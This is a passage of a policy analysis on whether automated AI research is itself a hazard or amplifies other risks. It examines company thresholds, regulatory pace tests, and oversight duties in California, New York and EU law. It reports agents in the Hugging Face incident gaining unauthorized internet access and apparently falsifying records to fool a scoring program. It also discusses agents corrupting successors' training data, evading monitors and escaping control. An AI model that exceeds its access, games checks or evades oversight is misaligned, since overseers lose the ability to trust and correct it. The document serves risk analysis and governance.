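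The definitions fit self-improvement less well. At the High level, which corresponds roughly to giving every researcher a good research assistant, OpenAI names no existing pathway to harm that the model would make worse. It treats the level as a sign that acceleration may be starting and that its investments in safety and security should be well advanced. At the Critical level, which corresponds to full automation, OpenAI's concern is that new capabilities and risks, including loss of human control, would emerge too fast for its oversight to handle. This is largely the amplifier view, even though OpenAI lists it under new threats.

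On the other hand, OpenAI put self-improvement on its main list of categories, where every entry must have a plausible causal pathway to severe harm. It could have used its separate list of "Research Categories", some of which "do not cause direct risks themselves" but could undermine the safeguards against other risks. It chose the main list because it thought a rapid acceleration would be hard to track and could have severe consequences that are hard to predict. So OpenAI thinks automated research deserves its own category, but it has not said that the research changes from an amplifier into a hazard between High and Critical.

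These definitions may not last. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would "evolve" the framework, a change that Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called a rewrite. The April 2025 version had said that OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. But when OpenAI designated its model Astra Critical for cybersecurity on 1 September, its announcement, *Path to Astra*, still linked to that version. Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described work on a further framework for documenting the safety of training runs. By the end of November, OpenAI had added safety reviews and wider monitoring, as its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explained, but it does not appear to have replaced the general definitions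 of High and Critical.

### From assistants to full automation

In 17 of the 25 interviews conducted by Field and colleagues, participants described how automation might progress from programming help to autonomous research. In the study's three stages, AI tools first speed up individual researchers, then handle parts of the research while people set the direction, and finally complete whole research cycles independently.

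These stages differ in who directs the work and how often anyone checks it. Speed alone does not separate them. One researcher at a leading company expected an assistant to make coding five times faster, and described the collaborative stage as "three to five times my speed".

As long as AI systems are only assistants, automation probably amplifies other risks a little. A person starts each task and sees the result, which limits how fast research can accelerate and gives people a chance to notice faults. A direct effect is also possible, since a model that writes training data can already pass on a flaw, but people would have many chances to catch it.

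People have fewer chances to check agents' work when they delegate projects, as Anthropic and OpenAI now do for part of their work. In four of the transcripts, participants expected agents to progress from software tasks of one or two hours to research projects of 40 hours or more. A supervisor who looks only at finished work would see 20 to 40 results from 40 hours of short tasks, but only one from a 40-hour project. Agents on long projects may also have access to the next model's training data and safety tests, so automated research could plausibly become a hazard in itself well before full automation.

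OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work before long, including defending against other models. It argues that this will let security improve along with the models it has to contain. A flaw common to several models could then affect both the automated research and the systems guarding it.

People can still interrupt delegated research. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and in September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. A flaw might therefore do serious damage at this stage without becoming permanent.

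Full automation could bring the largest acceleration, if returns to research effort and the supply of chips allow it. It could also bring the weakest oversight, though not necessarily, because a company that no longer needs people to do its research can still require them to approve it. One professor told Field and colleagues that "the human will become the bottleneck" and that companies would do whatever they could to take people out of the work. If that is right, people will stay involved only where a law or a company's own caution keeps them there. Without them, an AI system could shape several successors before anyone looked closely at the first.

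As AI research becomes more automated, it can become a hazard in itself while still amplifying other risks. For example, a fully automated laboratory might produce a model that helps terrorists make a virus, and later lose control of that model's successor.

### Fast and supervised, slow and unsupervised

Even so, the degree of automation is only a rough guide to the danger, because speed and oversight can change separately. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's agents propose 80 changes a week to its next model and its staff can properly check 100. The table shows how many changes go unchecked each week if the agents double their output, if the company halves its reviewing staff, or if both happen.

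| Changes proposed each week | Staff can check 100 | Staff can check 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 30 |
| 160 | 60 | 110 |

A company that doubled both its output and its reviewing capacity, to 200 changes a week, would still check every change, so the danger would come mainly from faster progress raising other risks. A company that kept its old pace but halved its reviewing staff would leave 30 changes a week unchecked, even though its research would be no faster.

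OpenAI's recent experience gives some idea of how much computing power supervision takes. Before the Hugging Face incident, it mainly monitored the internal use of its leading models and its most advanced reinforcement-learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error. It did not monitor every run in which a model used tools. OpenAI then widened the monitoring and estimated that this took about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models were using. If the total supply of computing power were fixed, monitoring would take about a sixth of it. That is a large share, but a company could give it up and still do research much faster than people could alone. Even with wider monitoring, though, the monitors may not recognise a problem when they see one.

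At the other extreme, a small laboratory with few chips might make slow progress while its agents ran all night and nobody read the logs. Its work would hardly affect the world's risk from pandemics or cyberattacks. It could still produce a model that its staff did not understand, but this could lead to a catastrophe only if the model was very capable.

### Counting a harm twice, or not at all

If a list of hazards includes both automated research and loss of control, the same catastrophe can easily be counted under both. In the earlier example with three hazards, the first analyst put loss of control at 8% and automation's own route at 2%, while the second put them at 5% and 5.1%, and both reached a total of 14.7%. Someone who combined the first analyst's 8% with the second's 5.1% would get 17.4%, and the extra 2.7 points would come from counting the same failures twice.

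Treating automation only as a factor has the opposite weakness, because it leaves out any risk that automation adds through hazards nobody has listed. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach, saying that automated AI R&D "is not tied to one particular harm pathway" but could worsen other risks, such as loss of control and the concentration of power.

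Some lists of AI risks leave out the concentration of power. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet its legal obligations in California and the European Union, covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Suppose a company's automated research gave it such an economic and military advantage that a government had to obey it. If the company neither hacked nor manipulated anyone, and its models did exactly as they were told, the outcome would fit none of the four categories. An analyst who used that list and counted automation only as a factor that raises the listed risks would record no harm.

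A narrow definition of loss of control can miss another case. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* argues that even a perfectly aligned AI system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, wrote the post, which appeared on 30 November.

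In a hypothetical laboratory, such a system runs the research and would stop if anyone asked, but nobody asks because nobody can judge whether its next proposal is wise. An inspector would find no misaligned model. Whether this is loss of control depends on the definition. OpenAI's governance framework defines loss of control as the inability to reliably "direct, modify, or shut down a model". People in this laboratory could still shut the system down, but it is doubtful that they could direct it.

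Neither gap proves that automated research is a hazard in itself. A better list could include the concentration of power, and a broader definition of loss of control could cover an obedient system that nobody understands. But it is risky to call automation only a factor that raises other risks before somebody makes those changes.

### Great-power war has both labels

Great-power war is an example of something that is both a risk factor and a hazard at the same time. A nuclear exchange could destroy civilisation directly. War also gives countries a reason to rush the development of pathogens and military AI, and makes them less likely to cooperate against other dangers. On Ord's estimates, war is mostly a risk factor, but the direct danger from nuclear weapons still deserves attention.

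The two effects can also occur together. A country might start a crash bioweapons programme during a conventional war and continue it after the first nuclear strike. The strike adds a direct danger without ending the indirect one. An analyst can include both, but if nuclear war already has its own row in the table, the row for great-power war has to leave out deaths from nuclear strikes.

OpenAI treats hacking in much the same way, as a danger in itself and as something that weakens the defences against other dangers. A model that is good at hacking could help criminals attack other people's computers. OpenAI also warns that if such a model could act for long periods without direction and get past the company's own sandboxes and monitoring, it could compromise OpenAI's ability to manage every other risk.

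### Choosing a label

There are at least three ways to classify automated research, and each has a drawback. The most informative is to go by mechanism, as the direct-effect test does, and count harm from faster progress as indirect and harm from lost oversight as direct. This approach doesn't give a single classification for the technology as a whole, and it requires finding out why control failed.

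Sometimes the causes cannot be separated even in principle. In the example of unchecked changes, doubling the output alone left 60 unchecked and halving the staff alone left 30, but doing both left 110. The extra 20 went unchecked only because both happened, so assigning them to either cause would be arbitrary. OpenAI's description of Critical self-improvement has the same problem, because there the speed itself defeats the oversight.

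Classifying by stage is simpler, since a company can say roughly how much of its research it has automated. But a rule that recognised a hazard only at full automation would miss a company whose staff had stopped checking the training data if its agents still needed people for ideas. It would also put a carefully supervised laboratory in the same class as an unsupervised one. A boundary based on oversight would avoid some of these problems. For example, OpenAI proposes that the industry's first shared threshold should focus on monitorability, which is how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

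The label can also depend on what it is used for. The Preparedness Framework, which guides OpenAI's decisions about its models, treats self-improvement as a separate category. OpenAI's governance framework lists it as one source of loss of control, along with misalignment and deception. These classifications are compatible, because a company deciding when to prepare needs to watch for automation, while a law about catastrophes can classify them by outcome. The thresholds for severe harm also differ. The Preparedness Framework requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, while the governance framework includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident.

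If the label depends on its purpose, however, a company may choose the label with the lightest duties. Under the 2025 framework, a High rating for self-improvement requires only security controls, such as protection against theft. A High rating for cybersecurity also requires safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside commentary on that version, notes that cybersecurity is the only category that triggers these safeguards. A model could therefore become an excellent research assistant, and its self-improvement rating alone would not require any protection against its own misalignment. In practice, a model that is good at research may well be good enough at hacking to need the safeguards anyway.

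It is probably best to use both labels but count each catastrophe only once in the total. An analyst could keep one row for loss of control and split it into failures in automated research and failures elsewhere. A note beside each hazard could record how much the speedup in research had increased the risk. Automated research would need its own row only for harms that no other row covered. Similarly, a city can count all fire deaths together and still have special rules for fireworks factories.

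## What would trigger regulation under each view?

Under a regulatory threshold, duties begin when a measurement crosses a set level. Regulators would measure expected harm under the hazard view and how fast AI is improving under the amplifier view.

Anterola and colleagues want minimum thresholds that outsiders could check at every company. They use both kinds of measurement, basing the thresholds on expected harm for cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on the pace of progress for automated research. At present each company writes its own thresholds, and often only its private tests can show whether a model has crossed them. A company with weak thresholds can therefore claim much the same safety standards as its competitors.

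### Expected harm

For any one kind of attack, the calculation multiplies three numbers:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × probability of success × harm per success

For example, criminals use phishing to trick people into giving up their passwords. Anterola and colleagues assume 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed at a cost of $10,000 each, for a total of $80 billion. They then assume that a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add 16 million attempts with a 12% success rate, resulting in 1.92 million more successful attacks and $19.2 billion more harm.

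The same calculation for ten kinds of attack gives about $68 billion of extra harm a year if the public can use the model over the internet. The figure doubles if the developer lets anyone download and modify the model, and falls to about $0.3 billion if only vetted customers have access. Laws in California and New York define catastrophic risk partly by damage of more than $1 billion, although California's law applies this threshold to a single incident, not a yearly total. A regulator who applied the $1 billion threshold to yearly harm would worry about a public release but not about a release limited to vetted customers.

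These results are less exact than they look. Anterola and colleagues chose most of the inputs so that harm without AI would total $500 billion, an outside estimate with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. They use a 60% success rate for attacks on company networks, but multiplying their estimates for the separate steps gives 8.4%, and they don't resolve the discrepancy. The calculation also gives almost $50 billion of extra harm for a model that never completes the main hacking test they rely on. The total is therefore of little use for distinguishing very dangerous models from less dangerous ones.

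Anterola and colleagues intend the calculation mainly as a guide to where a capability test should go. They propose that a model crosses the cyber threshold if it completes a 32-step simulated attack on a company's network even once. Mythos Preview did so in six of ten attempts. They propose no number for biological weapons, because attacks are very rare and no good test covers the whole process from planning to release.

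All three numbers in the formula are specific to a particular pathway, and without a pathway we can't say what counts as an attempt. Anterola and colleagues find no single pathway for automated research, and they say that nobody can model its possible pathways yet because nothing like it has happened before.

The hazard view describes a pathway to harm. Each new model that research agents help to train could count as an "attempt", and a flaw that reaches the model and people cannot later correct could count as a "success". But the view doesn't give the probability of success. Investigators can estimate that for phishing by counting last year's successful attacks, but they have no comparable cases here because no company has yet lost control of a model's successors.

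A regulator cannot use the cyber figures for automated research either. In those figures, the expected harm from a model that stays inside the company is less than $10 million a year, because they include only insider misuse, break-ins and model theft. Automated research happens inside the company, so the same calculation would make it look almost harmless. It would also leave out the Hugging Face incident, which involved no human attacker.

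### Thresholds the companies already have

For automated research, Anterola and colleagues looked for a minimum that the three leading companies had already accepted in their safety policies. All three policies refer to the pace of progress.

| Policy | What crosses the threshold | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025), Critical level | A superhuman AI research scientist, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the usual time, sustained for several months | 2024 |
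| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2 (April 2026) | Twice the rate of progress, if automation is plausibly a substantial cause | The rate expected without significant help from AI |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | A model that people have used to accelerate AI development, with progress "substantially accelerating" as a result | Historical rates |

OpenAI gives the example of going from its o1 model to its o3 model in four weeks. Anthropic explains that "double the rate" means two years' progress in one, which is harder to achieve than doubling researchers' productivity. If computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, the overall gain is ninefold. Two such years would give an 81-fold gain, which a company would have to achieve in a single year to cross the threshold.

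Rate thresholds fit the amplifier view because they depend on how soon new capabilities arrive, not on who checks the research. Anthropic's threshold fits especially well, because the company's stated concern is that the trend could lead to even greater acceleration. Google DeepMind's threshold for automated research also implies the amplifier view. However, Google DeepMind (2025) separately expanded its framework to cover misaligned models that might stop their operators from directing, modifying or shutting them down. This addition is closer to the hazard view, although it applies to any work a model does, not only research.

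A superhuman research agent would meet the first half of OpenAI's Critical threshold even if a chip shortage kept progress at its old pace. Of these research thresholds, this one is closest to the hazard view, because such an agent could do work that no human researcher could fully judge. But it depends only on the agent's ability, so a company could let competent but not superhuman agents work unsupervised without meeting it.

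Anthropic may be near its own threshold. In November 2026, after an 11-week investigation, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval includes Anthropic's threshold of two, but OpenAI's figure of five is well above it. The comparison with Anthropic's threshold is approximate because METR compared against the company's earlier pace, not the pace it would have had without AI.

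### Five times the trend for three months

To combine the companies' thresholds, Anterola and colleagues compare how much extra progress each implies. If OpenAI's "several months" means three, five times the normal pace gives 15 months' progress in three months, or 12 months more than usual. Anthropic's threshold of 24 months' progress in 12 also gives 12 extra months. They adopt the OpenAI version as the common minimum because it takes more advanced capabilities to cross, so a company that accepts either threshold should be able to accept it. Google DeepMind's wording is vague enough to fit.

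The two versions differ more than this suggests. A company that kept up twice the normal pace for five years would gain five extra years of progress without ever crossing the threshold in OpenAI's version.

A model would therefore meet the proposed threshold if it made AI progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. A regulator would apply this threshold in three steps.

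The first is to measure progress. Anterola and colleagues suggest the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. It goes back far enough to show a trend, and Epoch can add harder tests as models master the old ones. The index could still be useful even if it misses important abilities, because the regulator needs to know how quickly scores are changing, not how capable the models are in every respect.

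The second is to choose a baseline, meaning the average yearly rise in a company's scores over a past period such as 2024. The period has to stay fixed, because if a company doubled its pace every year and the regulator always compared it with the year before, the ratio would stay at two, even though after five years the company would be improving 32 times as fast as at the start.

The third is to compare the newest model with an earlier one from the same company, released at least three months before:

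ratio = (rise in score ÷ years between the models) ÷ baseline rise per year

If the ratio is five or more, the company has crossed the threshold.

Anterola and colleagues apply this rule to Mythos Preview, which scored 161 on Anthropic's own version of the index in April 2026. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145 in November 2025, 134 days earlier. Their baseline is the gain from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also 16 points but took 357 days, so the recent gain was about 2.7 times as fast (357/134). Opus 4.6 is too recent to count under the rule because it came out only 61 days before Mythos Preview, but measuring from it would still give a ratio of 3.3. To reach a ratio of five, Anthropic would have had to gain about 20 points in three months, more than it gained in the whole baseline period.

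The ratio depends heavily on the choice of comparison model, though. Mythos Preview came a little over 13 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 138, and scored 23 points higher. That gain was only about 1.3 times the baseline pace. The ratio of 2.7 partly reflects a sharp rise after a slow stretch, and nobody could tell in April whether the faster pace would last.

### What the pace threshold would miss

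Anterola and colleagues point out that the threshold lags behind a company's current research ability, because a new model's score shows how well the company did research before it had that model. By the time the ratio reaches five, the company already has a better research tool than the one that produced the acceleration. They accept this lag because they want a minimum standard that every company should be willing to adopt, and any company could set itself a stricter limit.

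Companies could also avoid the threshold by delaying releases. Suppose a model gains 21 points in three months, for a ratio of about 5.1. If the company uses it privately for another three months before releasing it, the gain appears to have taken six months and the ratio falls to about 2.6. Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date a model became available inside the company, but they recognise that outsiders might need an audit to find it.

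The threshold could also trigger regulation by mistake. A company far behind its competitors might gain 21 points in three months by copying their methods. It would cross the threshold even though several other companies already had stronger models and the world faced no new capability.

Showing that AI caused a speed-up would be difficult, but Anterola and colleagues argue that a regulator may not need to. If AI progress became five times faster because a company had bought more chips, society would still have less time to prepare for cyberattacks or biological weapons. This argument follows from the amplifier view, and it makes the threshold easier to use. It also means the threshold applies to fast AI progress in general, and to automated research only when it causes the speed-up.

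The fivefold threshold is based on what companies have accepted, not on how long defences take. In the earlier example of a defence that takes 12 months and can't be sped up, progress at five times today's pace would leave people exposed for more than eight months. The threshold could confirm that a dangerous acceleration was under way, but it would be a poor early warning.

### The complaint that OpenAI's threshold comes too late

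*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a post from May 2026, similarly criticizes the Critical threshold itself, arguing that about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before the "fifth of the time" test was met.

The post takes "several months" to mean six and assumes that the pace jumps straight from normal to five times normal. That would bring two and a half years' progress, which the post rounds up to three. With the three months that Anterola and colleagues assume, it would be only 15 months' progress. But a real acceleration would probably be gradual. If the pace rose steadily from normal to five times normal over a year, that year would bring three years' progress before the several months had begun. The complaint is therefore sound, although the exact figure depends on what "several" means, which OpenAI has not defined.

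One reply is that OpenAI did not intend this test to give the first warning. In its framework, the test is a lagging indicator, and the leading indicator, a superhuman research agent, would be enough on its own to cross the threshold. According to the post, this is also too late, since by then a model would already be better at AI research than the best people. The post also criticizes OpenAI for naming no test for such an agent. Yet OpenAI's framework requires a risk to be measurable to qualify for the main list.

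The post also objects that OpenAI decides for itself whether it has crossed the threshold. In the company's report on its GPT-5.5 model, self-improvement was the only main category that no outside organisation had evaluated.

Fortune (2026) reported an earlier dispute in which safety experts accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model with a High cyber rating, without the required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that a High rating triggered those safeguards only if the model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without direction. The framework mentions the two together when it describes the risk, but not in its list of required safeguards. Both readings are therefore possible, and a company that writes and applies its own rules can choose the one that suits it.

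The post's alternative is to halt development once a model's METR time horizon reaches two months, with an independent body making the decision. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. This threshold is more precise than "superhuman", but Anterola and colleagues noted in May that METR's test was running out of tasks that the best models could not do. Someone would have to build and validate much longer tasks before the threshold could be used. Some researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues worried more broadly that any precise red line would gradually stop matching the real risk.

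In November, OpenAI proposed industry-wide capability thresholds that would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Such a threshold applies as soon as a model reaches a set level, so nobody has to wait several months or agree on a baseline. The proposal does not include specific levels.

### Laboratories A and B

Two hypothetical laboratories illustrate how much the choice of threshold matters. In the past, each gained 16 points a year on the capabilities index.

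Laboratory A uses agents to double its pace to 32 points a year. Its staff check the training data for every new model, write the safety tests themselves and can explain each important change. Laboratory B keeps gaining 16 points a year, but it lets its agents choose the training data, write the tests and train each successor, and nobody reviews their work.

| Threshold | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
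|---|---|---|
| Five times trend for three months | Not crossed | Not crossed |
| Anthropic's doubling | Crossed if it lasts a year and automation is a substantial cause | Probably not crossed |
| Google DeepMind's "substantially accelerating" | Arguably crossed | Not crossed |
| OpenAI's superhuman research agent | Depends on the agents | Depends on the agents |
| Expected harm from loss of control | Probably not crossed | Possibly crossed |

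A regulator cannot detect laboratory B by comparing its pace with its own past trend, even with a threshold as low as 1.1 times that trend. B is dangerous because of what its staff have stopped doing, which does not affect its pace relative to trend.

Anthropic's wording could cover B by accident, because its baseline is the pace expected without significant help from AI. Suppose B has dismissed most of its researchers, and the rest would manage only eight points a year by themselves. B's 16 points would then be double the baseline, even though its pace had not changed. But if B had kept its researchers and moved them to other work, the regulator might decide that they could have achieved the same 16 points by themselves. Whether the wording covers B would therefore depend on a hypothetical staffing plan, and a careful laboratory that relied just as heavily on agents would get the same result.

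An expected-harm threshold could in principle distinguish the two laboratories. Suppose a loss of control would kill 10 million people, and the regulator acts when the expected toll exceeds 1,000 deaths a year. B trains two successors a year, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing the catastrophe, so its expected toll is 2,000. A trains four, but its reviews reduce the chance for each to one in a million, so its expected toll is 40. Only B crosses the threshold, even though A trains twice as many models.

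If B's chance were 1 in 100,000 instead, its expected toll would be 200 and it would escape regulation. Nobody has the evidence to tell those two probabilities apart. B could hire an expert to defend the lower probability, the regulator could hire one to defend the higher, and a court would have little basis for choosing between them.

Laboratory A also poses a risk, because its next model may be able to carry out serious cyberattacks a year earlier than expected. A misuse threshold, such as the simulated attack on a company's network, would catch that model once someone tested it, but hospitals and power companies would still have a year less to prepare. On the amplifier view, a pace threshold is meant to address this problem, and it would have to be set at two or lower to catch A.

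### Thresholds based on the work itself

Governments often regulate a dangerous activity by defining it. For example, a laboratory may need permission to work with certain viruses regardless of its chance of an accident. A regulator worried about laboratory B therefore does not have to estimate a death toll. Expected harm can still guide which activities to cover, much as Anterola and colleagues use it to choose a hacking test.

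OpenAI is one of two companies that have moved in this direction. In September 2026, it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. This rule would apply to both laboratories regardless of their pace. Laboratory A could describe how its staff had checked the run, while Laboratory B would have little to document.

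Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses any new advanced model to help build successors, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself, CEO says*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days. The rule applies to a particular use of the model, as the hazard view would suggest, but it is mainly meant to slow the feedback between one model and the next, which is closer to the amplifier view. Under this rule, Laboratory B could let its agents continue unreviewed after 14 days.

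A rule meant to catch B specifically could apply whenever agents prepare the training data or safety tests for a company's next model and no qualified person has reviewed their work. Regulators could apply this rule without a baseline or a probability, but they would need to define "review", because otherwise B could comply by paying one employee to approve everything unread.

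## What would developers have to do under each view?

A threshold determines when a company's duties begin but doesn't specify those duties. Laboratory A, which is fast and careful, mainly needs to give the rest of the world time to prepare for its models. Laboratory B's agents train each successor without supervision, so it needs to change how it works.

### Controls on the research

If automated AI research could itself cause a catastrophe, developers would have to prevent that inside the company. Before a new model could work on its successor, someone outside the team that built the model would have to approve the work. The company would have to contain its research agents, for instance by denying them internet access and permission to edit the tests used to evaluate them. Qualified staff would have to review each successor's training data and safety tests. The company would also have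 to decide in advance under what conditions it would stop the work.

Setting conditions in advance for halting a run makes it harder to dismiss a warning. OpenAI had evidence of unauthorized internet access by agents more than a month before the Hugging Face break-in. A written rule to halt any run with such access might have ended the tests then.

In 2024, an international group of scientists proposed that no AI system should improve itself or other AI systems without explicit human approval and assistance. Clymer and colleagues point out that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. Their own standard is that developers should thoroughly understand the safety-critical details of how they train and test their models, and should not let AI systems assess the safety evidence without a compelling reason to trust those systems. Meeting this standard would take more than a signature,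 because someone at the company would have to be able to explain why the data and tests were sound.

### Protection against faster progress

These controls would do little about laboratory A, which already has most of them. If automated research only raises other risks, developers would instead have to warn the government about rapid progress, limit its pace, and build stronger safeguards in the fields it makes more dangerous, such as biology and computer security.

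These duties can partly replace one another. In the earlier example of a 12-month defence, limiting AI progress to 1.5 times today's pace would prevent any exposure. If the defenders could finish in nine months, the limit could rise to twice today's pace with the same result.

Faster progress also calls for wider safety margins. Suppose a company needs six months to build safeguards against biological misuse, and its models gain 16 points a year on a capabilities index. It has to start building them when its best model is eight points below the dangerous level. If the pace of progress doubles, it has to start 16 points below, because its models will gain twice as much in the same six months.

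Another safeguard is to let defenders use a model first. Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, report that Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small set of cybersecurity partners in April 2026 and did not plan a general release, because the model's skill at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws could help attackers. This is a sensible response to a factor that raises other risks. But it did not limit what the model did inside Anthropic, where an early version had been available since 24 February.

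### What California's law counts as a catastrophe

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines the danger by its outcome. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the law, gives the definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's development, storage, use or deployment of a frontier model will "materially contribute" to a disaster. (A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations.) The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, a frontier model must also do at least one of the following:

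- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

Automated research is not on this list, so it falls under the definition only if it contributes to something that is.

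The law does not define "materially contribute", but the phrase seems fairly broad, since a contribution need not be the main cause. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts it with an earlier version of New York's RAISE Act, under which the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. Few amplifiers would have met that standard, because something can double the chance of an attack from 1% to 2% without making an attack probable.

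Suppose a company uses one model to develop a second, which later helps terrorists release a virus that kills 200 people. The definition refers to the developer's use of "a frontier model" and to an incident involving "a frontier model", but does not require them to be the same model. The company's use of the first model could therefore count as a material contribution. This adds little, because developing the second model would have counted anyway.

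The breadth of "materially contribute" would matter more if the harm came through another company's model. Suppose the first model discovers a training method, a rival copies it, and the rival's model helps the terrorists a year earlier than it otherwise would have. The first company contributed something, but lawyers could argue at length about whether the contribution was material and the harm foreseeable. The case against the company would be weaker still if it had only sped up the AI race, leaving hospitals less time to prepare. The phrase therefore probably covers automated research that raises a risk through an identifiable model, but not research that raises it through the general pace of AI progress, which is the amplifier view's main concern.

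The limit to a single incident also excludes harm spread across many small attacks. In the phishing example, the billions of dollars of extra harm came from attacks that each did $10,000 of damage, far below the legal threshold. According to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, an earlier draft also counted harm from a "scheme, or course of conduct". That wording might have covered one gang's campaign, but not attacks by thousands of unrelated criminals.

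The definition omits some of the other harms that an amplifier might worsen. If rivalry over AI led to a war, or officials used obedient models to seize power, the definition would apply only if a model had also done one of the three listed things. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

The definition fits the hazard view better. Its last item covers the final step of the route, in which a system escapes human control. The definition also includes development and use, so it can apply before a system reaches any customer.

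### Work that never leaves the company

SB 53 defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. A developer must publish a transparency report when it deploys a new model, so a model that stays inside the company never requires one.

Large developers do have other duties that cover internal use. Each must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk from using its own models, including the risk that a model will get around oversight. The framework must describe how the company reviews its safeguards when deciding whether to release a model or "use it extensively internally". Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses, the company must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use.

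In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) compare how US and European rules treat models that companies use only internally. They point out that SB 53 does not define "extensively". The word could refer to how long the company uses a model, how much work the model does, or how far staff rely on the results. The company also decides which changes to a model are large enough to require new disclosures. A model that staff adjust every day may change greatly without any one adjustment seeming important. California receives summaries instead of the underlying test results and has no independent way to check them.

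SB 53 sets no minimum standard for a framework, which is a bigger problem on the hazard view. Laboratory B could publish a framework saying that its agents prepare and test each successor without human review, and it would comply with that framework by doing so. Publication might still help, since customers, investors and employees could object to what they read.

The internal-use duties also apply only to companies whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. They would not apply to an independent start-up that raised billions of dollars and automated all its research but sold nothing, though it would still have to report critical safety incidents. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, has published a proposal that would help, under which duties might begin at a certain level of annual spending on AI research or computing power. The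 proposal would also regulate a developer's activities as a whole, including its protection against sabotage by insiders, rather than focusing on the properties of each model.

Most of the law's critical safety incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during tests designed to provoke it does not count. If an agent secretly corrupted its successor's training data and staff caught it, the company might have to tell the state within 15 days. The company would not have to report a flaw that the agent passed on by accident until somebody got hurt.

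It is unclear whether the Hugging Face break-in would qualify, because the agents were being tested on hacking, not deception, and apparently falsified records to fool a scoring program rather than OpenAI's staff.

### New York and the European Union

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its definition of catastrophic risk is almost the same as the one in California's law, so it covers a factor that raises other risks to about the same extent. Its internal-use duties are also nearly identical, except that a company needs the state's agreement to report less often than every three months. Companies have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California.

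New York also forbids large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement mainly identifies the company, its owners and its contacts, so the requirement is less like a licence than it sounds. Kwon and Casper think the regulator will at least learn from it which companies to ask about their internal models. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The first penalty would be less than 0.2% of annual revenue for a company large enough to have these duties.

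AI companies can use the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must always assess four risks, which CSET lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. Automated AI research is not one of the four, but Delaney and colleagues found that an appendix lists the ability to automate it among the sources of systemic risk. The code therefore treats automated research as a risk factor, but doesn't specify whether it acts directly or only through other hazards.

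Some of the code's requirements fit the hazard view. Delaney and colleagues note that signatories must protect against models that commit sabotage or copy themselves outside the company. Signatories must also tell the European AI Office how they use a model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models.

Readings of the AI Act differ on whether these duties apply to a model that the company never releases. Kwon and Casper think the Act usually covers such models. They argue that a company puts an AI system into service when it builds one for its own use, and that an explanatory passage in the Act then treats the model inside that system as if it were on the market. The Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but they doubt that this includes work to speed up commercial models. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) sets out the legal arguments on both sides and includes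 the research exemption among those against coverage.

Kwon and Casper also say that the code requires detailed reports only for models on the market, so regulators mostly receive a general description of how a company handles its internal models. If Kwon and Casper's own reading of the Act is correct, companies may have to submit detailed reports for many internal models too. Until a regulator or court decides, companies can choose the less demanding reading.

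The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in September 2025, would prohibit developers from deploying models that do not comply with it. But it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company. A developer could therefore let a non-compliant model train several successors without breaking the prohibition.

### How the main proposals divide

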